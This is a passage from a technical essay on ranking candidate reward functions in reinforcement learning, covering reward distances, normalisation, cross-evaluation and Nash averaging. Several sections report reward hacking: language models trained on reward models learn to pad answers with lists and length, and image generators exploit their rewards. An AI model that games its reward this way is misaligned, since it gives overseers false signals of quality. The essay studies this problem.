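Here $S'$ is a possible next state after the random action is taken in $s$, and $S''$ is a possible next state after it is taken in $s'$. The first two averages now involve only possible steps. The last average still pairs an $S'$ with an $S''$ that may not follow from it, but the two states are close together.

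Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD and EPIC on a reward they made that equals the shaped true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones, which an agent can never encounter. DARD gave this reward a distance of 0 from the true reward in both of their simulated tasks, while EPIC gave 0.64 in a navigation task and 0.53 in Reacher, a robot arm task.

The results for learned rewards in Reacher matter more in practice. A policy trained on a reward learned by regression earned 82.3, and one trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8. The preference reward was nevertheless slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC, at 0.165 against 0.182. The regression reward was closer under DARD, at 0.050 against 0.064, but that small gap gives little indication that its policy would earn more than twice as much.

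Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps earn nearly the same reward. Their example is a robot with short time steps and a reward equal to minus its distance to the goal, which is the DISTANCE reward in a realistic setting.

### STARC and the proof against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues describe a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each metric converts the rewards to a canonical form, divides each result by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance between them. The canonical form must remove both potential-based shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. For instance, if an action leads to either of two cells with equal chance, a reward of 1 for each cell is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. When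 each action has only one possible outcome, as in the corridor, redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible steps.

One canonical form that qualifies is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi_0}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi_0}(S')\big].$$

$V^{\pi_0}(s)$ is the return that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $S'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. $V^{\pi_0}$ serves as a potential, so by the shift formula VAL lowers every policy's return by $G_R(\pi_0)$, the return of the reference policy $\pi_0$. The range from worst to best return is a valid measure of size for the second step. With these two choices, a policy's return under the standardised reward is its gain over the reference policy divided by that range. This is the score that was 0 for SURVIVAL and 1 for CHECKPOINT.

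STARC's main advantage is a two-sided guarantee. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward the designer wants, $R_2$ is a candidate, and $J_1$ is the return under $R_1$. If the distance $d$ between the two rewards is sound, switching to a policy ranked higher under $R_2$ lowers $J_1$ by at most $U \cdot d$ times its range, where $U$ is a constant. If the distance is complete, a matching lower bound holds, so a large distance implies that some such switch lowers $J_1$ by a large fraction of its range. All STARC metrics are sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors.

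EPIC isn't sound, and the proof shows how badly it can mislead:

1. Take a canonical reward $R_1$ that distinguishes between policies, and let $R_2 = -R_1$. The best policy under $R_2$ is the worst under $R_1$, so following $R_2$ costs all of $R_1$'s range.
2. Multiply both rewards by a tiny positive number. Neither reward's ranking of policies changes, so the cost is still the whole range.
3. Add to both a large reward of the same pattern that is pure $S'$-redistribution. Again no ranking changes.
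4. The two rewards now consist almost entirely of the part they share, so the EPIC distance between them is close to 0. Shrinking the number in step 2 brings it as close as one likes.

No constant $U$ can satisfy the bound for such pairs. In the corridor, one reward might give 1 for entering cell 4 and another might take 1 away, while both offer thousands for jumps of several cells at once. No robot can make those jumps. The two rewards want opposite things, and EPIC would rate them as nearly identical. (The proof assumes the version of EPIC that gives some weight to every conceivable transition.)

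This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gleave and colleagues. Their bound grows with $\|R_A\|_2$, which includes the rewards in the thousands for impossible jumps, so it allows a large loss even when the distance is small. The two groups disagree about how to measure loss, and Skalse and colleagues have the better case, since a designer cares what share of the achievable return a policy gives up.

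There are fewer results on DARD. It isn't complete in some environments, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible steps. It has no proven bound on lost return, and it is unclear whether DARD's transformed reward ranks policies in the same order as the original reward.

In practice, the improvement is smaller than the theory might suggest. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states, and correlated each distance with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric based on VAL. The choice of size measure could matter more than the choice of canonical form. In one combination, EPIC's canonical form gave a correlation of only 0.052.

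Estimating the distance from sampled transitions in Reacher gave the expected ranking, with a shaped copy of the true reward nearest and its negative furthest away. But the estimated distance was 0.90 for the shaped copy, whose real distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative. The estimate adds up absolute differences, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

### When most transitions are missing

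Even possible transitions may be absent from a designer's data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 cells. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages are meant to cover all the conceivable transitions. In a test with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues computed the canonical form of the same transition under many random potentials. With complete data the result was always the same. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

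The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is an alternative that averages over the transitions that follow one another in the sample and adds four more terms to cancel the potentials that remain. Let $M$ be the largest absolute potential and $Z$ the largest absolute unshaped reward. Under simplifying assumptions about which transitions are missing, the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the reward, is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. These are worst-case bounds, so the three methods may compare differently on a particular data set.

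Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between rewards and shaped copies of themselves, which should be 0. SRRD approached 0 with the least data. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the sample covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that did not remove shaping. In a second test, they used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, across seven domains and four kinds of reward. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points.

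They object to VAL because estimating $V^{\pi_0}$ can take about as much computation as some methods of learning a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. The objection is weak for a designer who has already trained a policy on each candidate.

### Distance from what?

The distance between PROGRESS and CHECKPOINT is the same in both directions, so it measures how much the two disagree but not which is right. To rank candidates, the designer has to measure every distance from a single trusted reward, and the experiments that predicted policy performance all measured from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping similar rewards instead and favouring the larger groups, which evaluates the candidates by comparing them with one another.

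Our designer can still trust the task reward. If it is a function of single steps, such as 1 for entering cell 4, its distance from each candidate is well defined even though no robot has ever reached the goal. (A measure such as landing time, which scores only complete episodes, would not qualify.) But computing the distance requires data that includes the goal. In transitions recorded from four failing robots, the task reward is always 0, so its correlation with any candidate is undefined. The designer would have to supply successful steps by hand or start a simulated robot next to the goal.

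Even then, the reward nearest to the task reward is the task reward itself, at a distance of 0, and the designer gave up on that because no agent could learn from it. These distances measure whether a reward is accurate, not how easy it is to learn from. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues correctly find a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense, shaped one, but an agent might learn from only one of them. Distance from the task reward could therefore help rule out candidates that encourage the wrong behaviour, but a designer would need other evidence to choose among the rest.

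Even without a trusted reward, the distances can reduce the number of training runs. If a language model writes 16 rewards and five are nearly the same function in different units, the designer can train on only one of those five. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a similar screening before training.

### Comparing utilities between people and moral theories

Economists and philosophers faced the problem of arbitrary scales long before reinforcement learning. Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility function, and multiplying the function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves those preferences unchanged. As Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice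 as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob. Ranking CHECKPOINT's 15 above PROGRESS's 2 relies on the same kind of claim.

They treat moral uncertainty as formally the same problem. Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right may want to give more weight to the theory on which more is at stake, but the theories have no common unit. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines two normalisations that have been proposed as solutions. Max-min normalisation is the same as range normalisation. Max-mean normalisation sets the best option to 1 and the average option to 0, so it is the ratio $Z_f$ with an average option as its reference.

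Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, so that every theory's evaluations of the available options are equally spread out. One way to try this in the corridor is to treat the random robot's episodes as the options:

$$\frac{G_f(\pi^f) - \mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the random robot's return under $f$. The half-trained scores are 0.26 for PROGRESS, 0.41 for SURVIVAL, 3.07 for CHECKPOINT and 1.98 for DISTANCE. Full training raises PROGRESS to 1.64 and DISTANCE to 2.82. The tie has gone, because this method doesn't give every optimum the same value, and CHECKPOINT wins at both stages. The score is high when a policy earns far more than a random robot is likely to, and steady shuttling is an unlikely thing for a random robot to do.

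This literature hasn't settled on one correct scale. Another post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill to find a principled normalisation, and says the work failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that every normalisation of the kind it considers is vulnerable to lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets a single utility function dictate the outcome. The wall penalty that raised PROGRESS from 0.50 to 0.98 is one such irrelevant alternative. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration rates worse than the opposite series.

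Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance because it gives each person or theory an "equal say" in a joint decision. Every theory assigns a value to every option, and the decision-maker also has some view of how likely each theory is to be right. The largest difference in the designer's problem is that there is no such joint decision, because each reward in an own-return ranking scores only the policy trained on it, and the designer has no probabilities for which reward is right.

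## Whether candidates can judge one another

An own-return ranking uses each reward to score only the policy trained on it, but any of the designer's four rewards can score any of the four policies. This takes little compute, because the policies already exist and each reward only needs to be summed over the recorded episodes. The results form a cross-evaluation matrix, with a row for each trained policy and a column for each candidate reward. A candidate acts as a judge when it scores policies trained on other candidates.

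For the half-trained robots the matrix is:

| Policy trained on | Judge PROGRESS | Judge SURVIVAL | Judge CHECKPOINT | Judge DISTANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | 2 | 10 | 3 | −21 |
| SURVIVAL | 0 | 10 | 0 | −40 |
| CHECKPOINT | 0 | 10 | 15 | −35 |
| DISTANCE | 3 | 10 | 3 | −13 |

Each candidate's own return lies on the diagonal, so ranking candidates by these returns compares numbers from different columns. Only comparisons within a column are sound. In the PROGRESS column, for example, the DISTANCE robot scores 3 and PROGRESS's own robot scores only 2. This counts in favour of the DISTANCE robot, since it wasn't trained to collect PROGRESS reward. It can happen only while the PROGRESS policy is suboptimal, because no other policy can score higher in that column than an optimal one.

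*EvoRubrics* (2026) uses a matrix of this kind to train a language model. For each question, the model writes several answers and a rubric generator writes several sets of grading criteria. The system scores every answer under every set, and an answer's reward is the average of its normalised scores. This reduces the noise from any single set. The designer's matrix has an extra difficulty, because each policy was trained to score well in one of the columns.

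### Leaving out a policy's own reward

The obvious precaution is to ignore that column. With $K$ candidates, the leave-one-out score of the policy trained on $f$ is

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g \neq f} N_g(\pi^f),$$

where $N_g$ is the range-normalised return under judge $g$. In the table below, the numbers in brackets are the ones that the average leaves out.

| Policy trained on | Judge PROGRESS | Judge SURVIVAL | Judge CHECKPOINT | Judge DISTANCE | Leave-one-out score |
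|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | (0.50) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| SURVIVAL | 0 | (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CHECKPOINT | 0 | 1 | (1) | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| DISTANCE | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | (0.79) | 0.65 |

Cross-evaluation corrects the ranking here, placing DISTANCE first, PROGRESS second, and the two useless rewards last. Subtracting a reference policy could separate them this way only if the designer already knew that shuttling was a failure. Cross-evaluation doesn't require that knowledge, because the CHECKPOINT robot loses its high score as soon as its own reward stops counting.

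The SURVIVAL judge does not distinguish between the policies, because it gives 10 to every robot that misses the goal. It still adds a score of 1 to every average except its own policy's. Without this judge, the averages are 0.38 for PROGRESS, 0 for SURVIVAL, 0.07 for CHECKPOINT and 0.48 for DISTANCE. The order stays the same, but CHECKPOINT falls further behind.

This effect occurs because leave-one-out scoring uses a different set of judges for each policy. A generous judge raises the score of every policy but its own, so a candidate can improve its rank just by giving low marks. The gap between DISTANCE and PROGRESS also comes from the difference in judges. SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT, the only judges that score both policies, each give the two equal marks. DISTANCE leads because its robot gets 0.75 from PROGRESS, while the PROGRESS robot gets 0.56 from DISTANCE, and these are shares of two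 different ranges. The order is right, but the better reason for it is that the PROGRESS and DISTANCE columns both rank the DISTANCE robot first.

The ranges themselves can distort the ranking. Suppose PROGRESS again has the penalty for pushing against the wall, which widens its range without affecting any of the four robots. The PROGRESS judge then gives every robot at least 0.96, and CHECKPOINT's leave-one-out score rises from 0.38 to 0.70, overtaking PROGRESS, which stays at 0.59.

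A designer can avoid this by measuring each column from the lowest to the highest return among the four trained policies, which also removes the need to find the best and worst achievable returns. SURVIVAL's column then has no range, so the designer has to drop it. The scores become 0.45, 0, 0.09 and 0.60, in the same order as before, with or without the wall penalty.

A judge that is harmless while every policy fails may distort the ranking later. After full training, the PROGRESS and DISTANCE robots walk to the goal and earn only 3 from SURVIVAL, its lowest possible return. With the original ranges, PROGRESS and DISTANCE both score 0.40 and CHECKPOINT scores 0.38, so the gap has almost disappeared. The designer can use task return instead by then, but on a task where success comes in stages, a judge like SURVIVAL might start to penalise progress before any policy has a task return above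 zero.

### Ranks, votes and standard deviations

The Borda count, a method from voting theory, avoids normalisation. Each judge gives 3 points to the policy with the highest return in its column, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and 0 to the last, and tied policies share the points for their places. The PROGRESS judge, for example, gives 3 points to the DISTANCE robot, 2 to its own robot and half a point to each of the other two. The totals are 9 for DISTANCE, 7 for PROGRESS, 6 for CHECKPOINT and 2 for SURVIVAL. Without each judge's points for its own policy, the totals are 6, 5, 3 and 0.5, and the order is unchanged.

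The Borda count uses only the order within each column, so multiplying a reward by 8 or adding the wall penalty does not change the count. But it also ignores how large the differences are. The CHECKPOINT judge's own robot would get the same 3 points from that judge if it had earned 3.01 instead of 15.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* selects a reward by majority vote among several evaluators written by language models. Each evaluator ranks the candidate rewards by its own procedure, but only its top-ranked candidate counts in the vote. The evaluators are separate from the candidates, so none of them has a policy of its own in the comparison.

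Another idea is to keep the own return and use the rest of its column only to set the scale:

$$\frac{G_f(\pi^f) - \text{mean of } f\text{'s column}}{\text{standard deviation of } f\text{'s column}}.$$

This gives 1.69 for CHECKPOINT, 1.32 for DISTANCE and 0.58 for PROGRESS. It is undefined for SURVIVAL, because all four policies score the same under that reward. CHECKPOINT ranks first again because the formula measures how far a policy stands out from the others under its own reward. With four policies, the highest possible value is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which a policy reaches when the other three tie below it. CHECKPOINT comes close because no other robot does anything like shuttling.

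PROGRESS scores badly because the DISTANCE robot also earns a high PROGRESS return, which raises the column's mean. That agreement ought to count in PROGRESS's favour. When two candidates reward the same useful behaviour, each one's policy does well in the other's column, and both candidates lose points. Standardising each candidate's own return therefore favours unusual rewards over rewards that agree with others, even though being unusual is a poor sign of quality.

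### The problem of copies

Suppose a language model writes CHECKPOINT three times, with different variable names but the same rewards. The designer doesn't notice the duplicates, trains six policies, and computes each leave-one-out score from five judges.

| Candidates | PROGRESS | SURVIVAL | CHECKPOINT | DISTANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.59 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| With one extra copy of CHECKPOINT | 0.49 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
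| With two extra copies of CHECKPOINT | 0.43 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

DISTANCE leads CHECKPOINT by less than 0.001 with one extra copy of CHECKPOINT on the panel, but CHECKPOINT leads clearly with two. Leaving out a policy's own reward has little effect when an identical reward stays on the panel, because the copy gives the policy the same return. The Borda count has the same weakness. With two extra copies, making six policies, and 5 points for a first place, the totals are 18 for each CHECKPOINT policy, 17 for DISTANCE, 15 for PROGRESS and 4 for SURVIVAL.

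If the designer recognises the copies and ignores all three when scoring a CHECKPOINT policy, that policy's score returns to 0.38. DISTANCE stays at 0.47 and PROGRESS at 0.43, because the three copies of CHECKPOINT still score them low. The order is right again, but the margin is small. Keeping only one copy restores the original scores.

Near-copies cause the same distortion and are harder to spot. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents, A, B and C, whose average scores on three tasks are 86, 85 and 84. Adding a minor variant of the third task, on which C is by far the strongest, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88. This reverses the order, although the added task tests nothing new.

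A distance such as EPIC can help find them, but the designer would have to choose a cutoff distance, and the ranking might depend on that choice.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to remove the need for a cutoff. It treats the matrix as a game between two players. One player spreads weights $p_i$ over the policies and tries to make the average score high, while the other spreads weights $q_j$ over the judges and tries to make it low:

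$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the normalised score of policy $i$ under judge $j$. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights. A policy's Nash average is its average score across the judges, weighted by their equilibrium weights, $\sum_j S_{ij}\, q_j^*$.

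Adding a copy of a judge leaves every policy's score unchanged. Weight on the copy has the same effect as weight on the original, so the second player gains no new option, and the two columns split the weight that one had before. Balduzzi and colleagues prove this for copies of both agents and tasks. Their guarantee is weaker for near-copies, because a small change in the matrix can make the equilibrium weights jump, although the old weights remain nearly as good as the new ones.

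In the corridor, the equilibrium puts a weight of 0.52 on the PROGRESS judge, 0.48 on the CHECKPOINT judge and nothing on the other two. SURVIVAL gets no weight because it gives everyone full marks, which is no use to a player who wants low scores. The Nash averages are:

- 0.35 for PROGRESS
- 0 for SURVIVAL
- 0.48 for CHECKPOINT
- 0.48 for DISTANCE

Two extra copies of CHECKPOINT change none of these numbers. The three identical judges simply get a weight of 0.16 each.

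In this example, Nash averaging solves the copies problem that leave-one-out scoring has, but it leaves CHECKPOINT tied for first place. Such ties are typical of the method, since every policy with a positive weight at equilibrium has the same score. CHECKPOINT's 0.48 comes entirely from the full mark it gives its own robot, which leave-one-out scoring would exclude. The game's matrix must have a number in every cell, including the diagonal, so leaving out a candidate's own return would mean making up a number to replace it.

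When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging themselves, the result was also a tie. They used published scores for 20 agents, including one human, on 54 Atari games. A plain average ranked the best programs above the human. Nash averaging gave more weight to games where the programs did badly, and the human tied with the best programs. They conclude that the collection contained too many games that suit current programs. A panel of rewards could be lopsided in the same way if most of them suited one kind of policy.

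*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes the method because a handful of tasks can decide the result even when there is plenty of data, and because a method unaffected by copies leaves no way to give an important task more weight. Both objections apply to the corridor, where two judges decide the whole result and a designer with good reason to trust DISTANCE can't give it more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces the idea to maximal lotteries, an older voting method, and notes that extensions of Nash averaging to more general games don't always remain unaffected by copies.

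Balduzzi and colleagues warn of "garbage in, garbage out". If every candidate rewarded some kind of loop, the equilibrium would be a weighting of loop rewards. Nash averaging's protection also covers only judges with identical columns. A reward of 1 for every change of cell would give the four robots 2, 0, 10 and 3. This column differs from CHECKPOINT's, so Nash averaging would treat the reward as a separate judge, even though both rank the shuttling robot first.

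A deeper difficulty is whether agreement between candidates should count at all. Gleave and colleagues suggested favouring the larger groups when candidates fall into clusters of similar rewards, whereas Nash averaging gives a group of identical judges no more weight than one. If five engineers who have never met all write the same reward, their agreement is some evidence that the reward is good, but if a language model writes the same reward five times, the designer has learned little more than from the first. The matrix looks the same in both cases, so the choice between the two methods depends on how the candidates were produced.

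### When a majority is right

The value of agreement follows from a calculation that goes back to Condorcet in 1785. Take two policies, one of which really is better, and ask nine judges which it is. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.6 and the judges err independently. A majority is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73.$$

If 99 independent judges are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability about 0.98. If the judges are all right or wrong together, the probability stays at 0.6 however many there are. If each judge is right with probability only 0.4, the majority of nine independent judges is right with probability 0.27, which is worse than a single judge. Cross-evaluation therefore needs judges that are better than chance and whose errors are not too closely related.

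The corridor comes close enough to meeting both conditions. The four half-trained robots form five pairs in which one robot finished nearer the goal than the other. PROGRESS and DISTANCE put all five in the right order. SURVIVAL ties every pair, and CHECKPOINT gets two right, two wrong and ties the fifth, so both do as well as a coin toss. No judge is worse than chance, and only CHECKPOINT makes the shuttling error. The leave-one-out ranking worked because half of the panel was good, which the designer of a real task can't assume.

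Errors usually fall somewhere between complete independence and complete agreement. A standard formula gives a sense of how much dependence costs. An average of $n$ equally reliable measurements whose errors have correlation $\rho$ is as precise as an average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, nine measurements are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. A designer with such a panel would gain more from one judge of a different kind than from a hundred of the same kind.

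*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a figure in that range for language models that serve as judges. Nine models from seven families answered questions from three collections about how one sentence bears on another, and together they were worth roughly 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, and little or no more accurate than the best single model. Better weighting couldn't make up for this, because the votes didn't contain the missing information.

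### Whether rewards from one source share errors

Candidate reward functions now often come from a single language model, and there is some evidence on how much they differ. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rewards for a car-racing video game. (This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues who built Eureka.) Each reward is a weighted sum of components, and the language model writes the components and sets their weights.

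They applied the generated rewards to a common set of recorded laps, driven by policies at various stages of training, and correlated each one with the reward that had produced their best agent. Then they adjusted the weights of each generated reward to maximize this correlation, which brought the average to nearly 1.0. Correlations with the reward that human experts had designed for the game also rose but remained clearly lower.

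The generated rewards match so well because the language model mostly combined the same components in different proportions. All 200 rewards that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues analysed rewarded forward progress, discouraged collisions and penalised leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving.

The candidates can still be of some use as judges of one another. As originally written, they had different weights, so they traded speed against collisions differently. Averaging scores across a panel of candidates could offset one candidate's badly chosen weight, but it couldn't make up for a component that every candidate lacked, because the omission wouldn't show up in any column of the matrix.

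The figure of nearly 1.0 probably overstates how similar the rewards are in practice. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights to maximise the correlation, and even almost perfectly correlated rewards can train different policies. They adjusted the weights of two weak rewards to match the best one, then trained new agents. In one of the two cases, the agent finished higher in its races but collided more often than expected from the match. They also found almost no relation (a correlation of −0.18) between a generated reward's similarity to the experts' reward and its agent's finishing position. So disagreement with a respected reward is weak evidence against a candidate, at least in this game.

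Asking several language models to write the candidates might give more variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models differ, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

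Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made the same errors more often. They also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for company and design. A designer who picks the most accurate models available to write rewards may therefore be picking the ones most likely to make the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts even people who answer independently. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from designing reward functions. The finding gives reason to doubt that language models err independently, but it doesn't measure how much their reward functions share errors.

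Kim and colleagues then scored the models against one model's answers instead of the true answers. This overrated models less accurate than the reference model, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the reference model was wrong. Something similar happens in the CHECKPOINT column, where the DISTANCE robot scores only 3 out of 15 because it walked past cell 1 to cell 3.

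### Training on one reward and scoring with others

An experiment on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, comes closer to the cross-evaluation matrix. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data. All 25 were almost equally accurate on new examples from that data.

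The scores diverged once a reward model had influenced the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, then had the others score its choice. The model that made the choice gave it the highest score. Models that shared its pretraining scored it somewhat lower, and models with different pretraining scored it much lower. So the choosing model's own score was inflated, and the inflation partly carried over to models with the same pretraining. A leave-one-out score would have the same bias if the panel included models that share the candidate's pretraining.

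Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with arbitrary zero points. The usual training method uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt doesn't affect training. The constant can differ between models, which would make the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. To solve this, they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

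Combining five reward models helped on a summarisation task. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% when summaries were chosen by the mean score of five models with shared pretraining, and 90% when the five had different pretraining. More cautious rules, such as taking the lowest of the five scores, made little difference overall.

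However, the language model still showed five bad habits after training against the combined score, because all the reward models scored them too highly. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and people didn't prefer them to other answers. After training, about half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied far more of the original text. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers beyond the reward models' data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

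The larger reward model used as a judge had learned from the same preference data as the rewards under test. PaLM 2, a separate language model that hadn't seen that data, was more useful as a judge because it detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Later researchers have looked for sources of variety that need less compute, such as several scoring heads on one shared network, according to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025).

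These policies trained against the whole panel, whereas the designer's judges score a policy only after it has trained on a different reward. Shared errors should therefore do less damage, because training doesn't push the policy towards errors that only the other judges make. But if the policy's own reward shares an error with the panel, the policy will learn to exploit that error and the panel will give the policy a high score.

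A more recent study of image generation follows the designer's procedure closely. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and tracked its scores under several others. Training on an object detector, which checks that the picture contains what the prompt requested, raised the detector's score but lowered the scores for visual quality. Training on HPS, a model of human taste, raised the HPS score and a related aesthetic score but made the pictures match their prompts less well. These runs look successful when judged by the reward used in training, and the losses are visible in the scores from the other rewards.

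A lower score under another reward doesn't prove harm, however. On a separate benchmark that combines consistency with the prompt, realism and looks, the untrained generator scored 0.28. The versions trained on a single reward scored between 0.33 and 0.37, even though each had dropped under some of the other rewards.

Hong and colleagues also found a fault that cross-evaluation would miss. Whichever reward they trained on, the pictures contained duplicated limbs, distorted objects or merged figures. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as free of such faults and the other as faulty. They counted how often each of eight existing rewards scored the better picture higher, counting a tie as half.

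| Reward | Better picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

These rewards come from different research groups and use different methods, so they are more varied than the set most designers could put together. Two of them still do worse than chance on this fault, and two more do barely better than chance. The object detector and ORM score most pairs as ties, much as SURVIVAL gives the same score to every robot that misses the goal. Training on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier results than training on either alone, but the distortions remained.

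None of these experiments ranks reward functions by leave-one-out score and then checks the order against task return, so it is still unknown how often the repair would work on real tasks. Hong and colleagues did better on the distorted pictures by adding a different kind of information. They used about 200 images, with and without visible faults, to tune the instructions of a general vision-language model. The resulting judge reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the same pairs.

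## What to rank by when every candidate scores zero on the task

The judge that Hong and colleagues tuned did better than the eight existing rewards because people had marked which pictures were distorted, and none of the rewards had that information. A designer whose candidates all have a task return of zero also needs information about the task that doesn't come from the candidates. One way to recognise it is to check whether the ranking could change if the task changed while the candidates, the environment and the trained policies stayed the same.

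Ranking by own returns doesn't take into account what the designer wants, and normalising the returns doesn't change that. Cross-evaluation has the same problem, because its panel consists of the same four rewards whatever the designer wants. Its leave-one-out score ranked DISTANCE first, and would do so even for the designer who wants the robot to finish in cell 0, although the DISTANCE robot finishes three cells away.

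Passing this change-of-task test is necessary but not sufficient. A judge who misread every task description would pass, because each new description would produce a new ranking, even though every ranking could be wrong. The designer also has to ask how often a source is right, what resources it needs, and whether it depends on the candidates in some less obvious way.

### Graded progress

Success is usually the last of several stages, and a designer can score the earlier ones. In the corridor, the designer can measure the farthest cell each robot reached, which gives 3 to DISTANCE, 2 to PROGRESS, 1 to CHECKPOINT and 0 to SURVIVAL. This takes almost no extra work, because the designer already has recordings of all four robots. For the cell-0 task, the designer would instead measure how close to cell 0 each robot finishes, which puts SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT ahead of the other two. So the measure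 passes the test, and its order is right for the original task.

This score is still a proxy, and a small change to the corridor can make it a bad one. Suppose a locked door blocks cell 4 and the key is in a room to the left of cell 0. A robot that has learned to fetch the key but not yet to use it scores 0, while a robot that just stands in front of the door scores 3. Counting stages (key in hand, door open, goal reached) would fix this, but the designer has to know the stages.

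The measure also resembles one of the candidates, PROGRESS, whose return is the number of the cell where the robot finishes. That cell differs from the farthest cell only for the CHECKPOINT robot, so scoring by the farthest cell more or less means ranking the candidates by PROGRESS's return. This is reasonable here because the designer knows where the goal is and that nothing blocks the way. But any reward for nearness to the goal will do well by this measure, including on tasks where nearness is the wrong thing to reward.

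The ranking becomes completely circular again if a language model writes new candidates and receives their scores as feedback, as in Eureka. The easiest way to score well is to use the ranking measure itself as the reward. If the model does this, the leading candidate's own return is the same number as its ranking score.

### Judging pairs of policies

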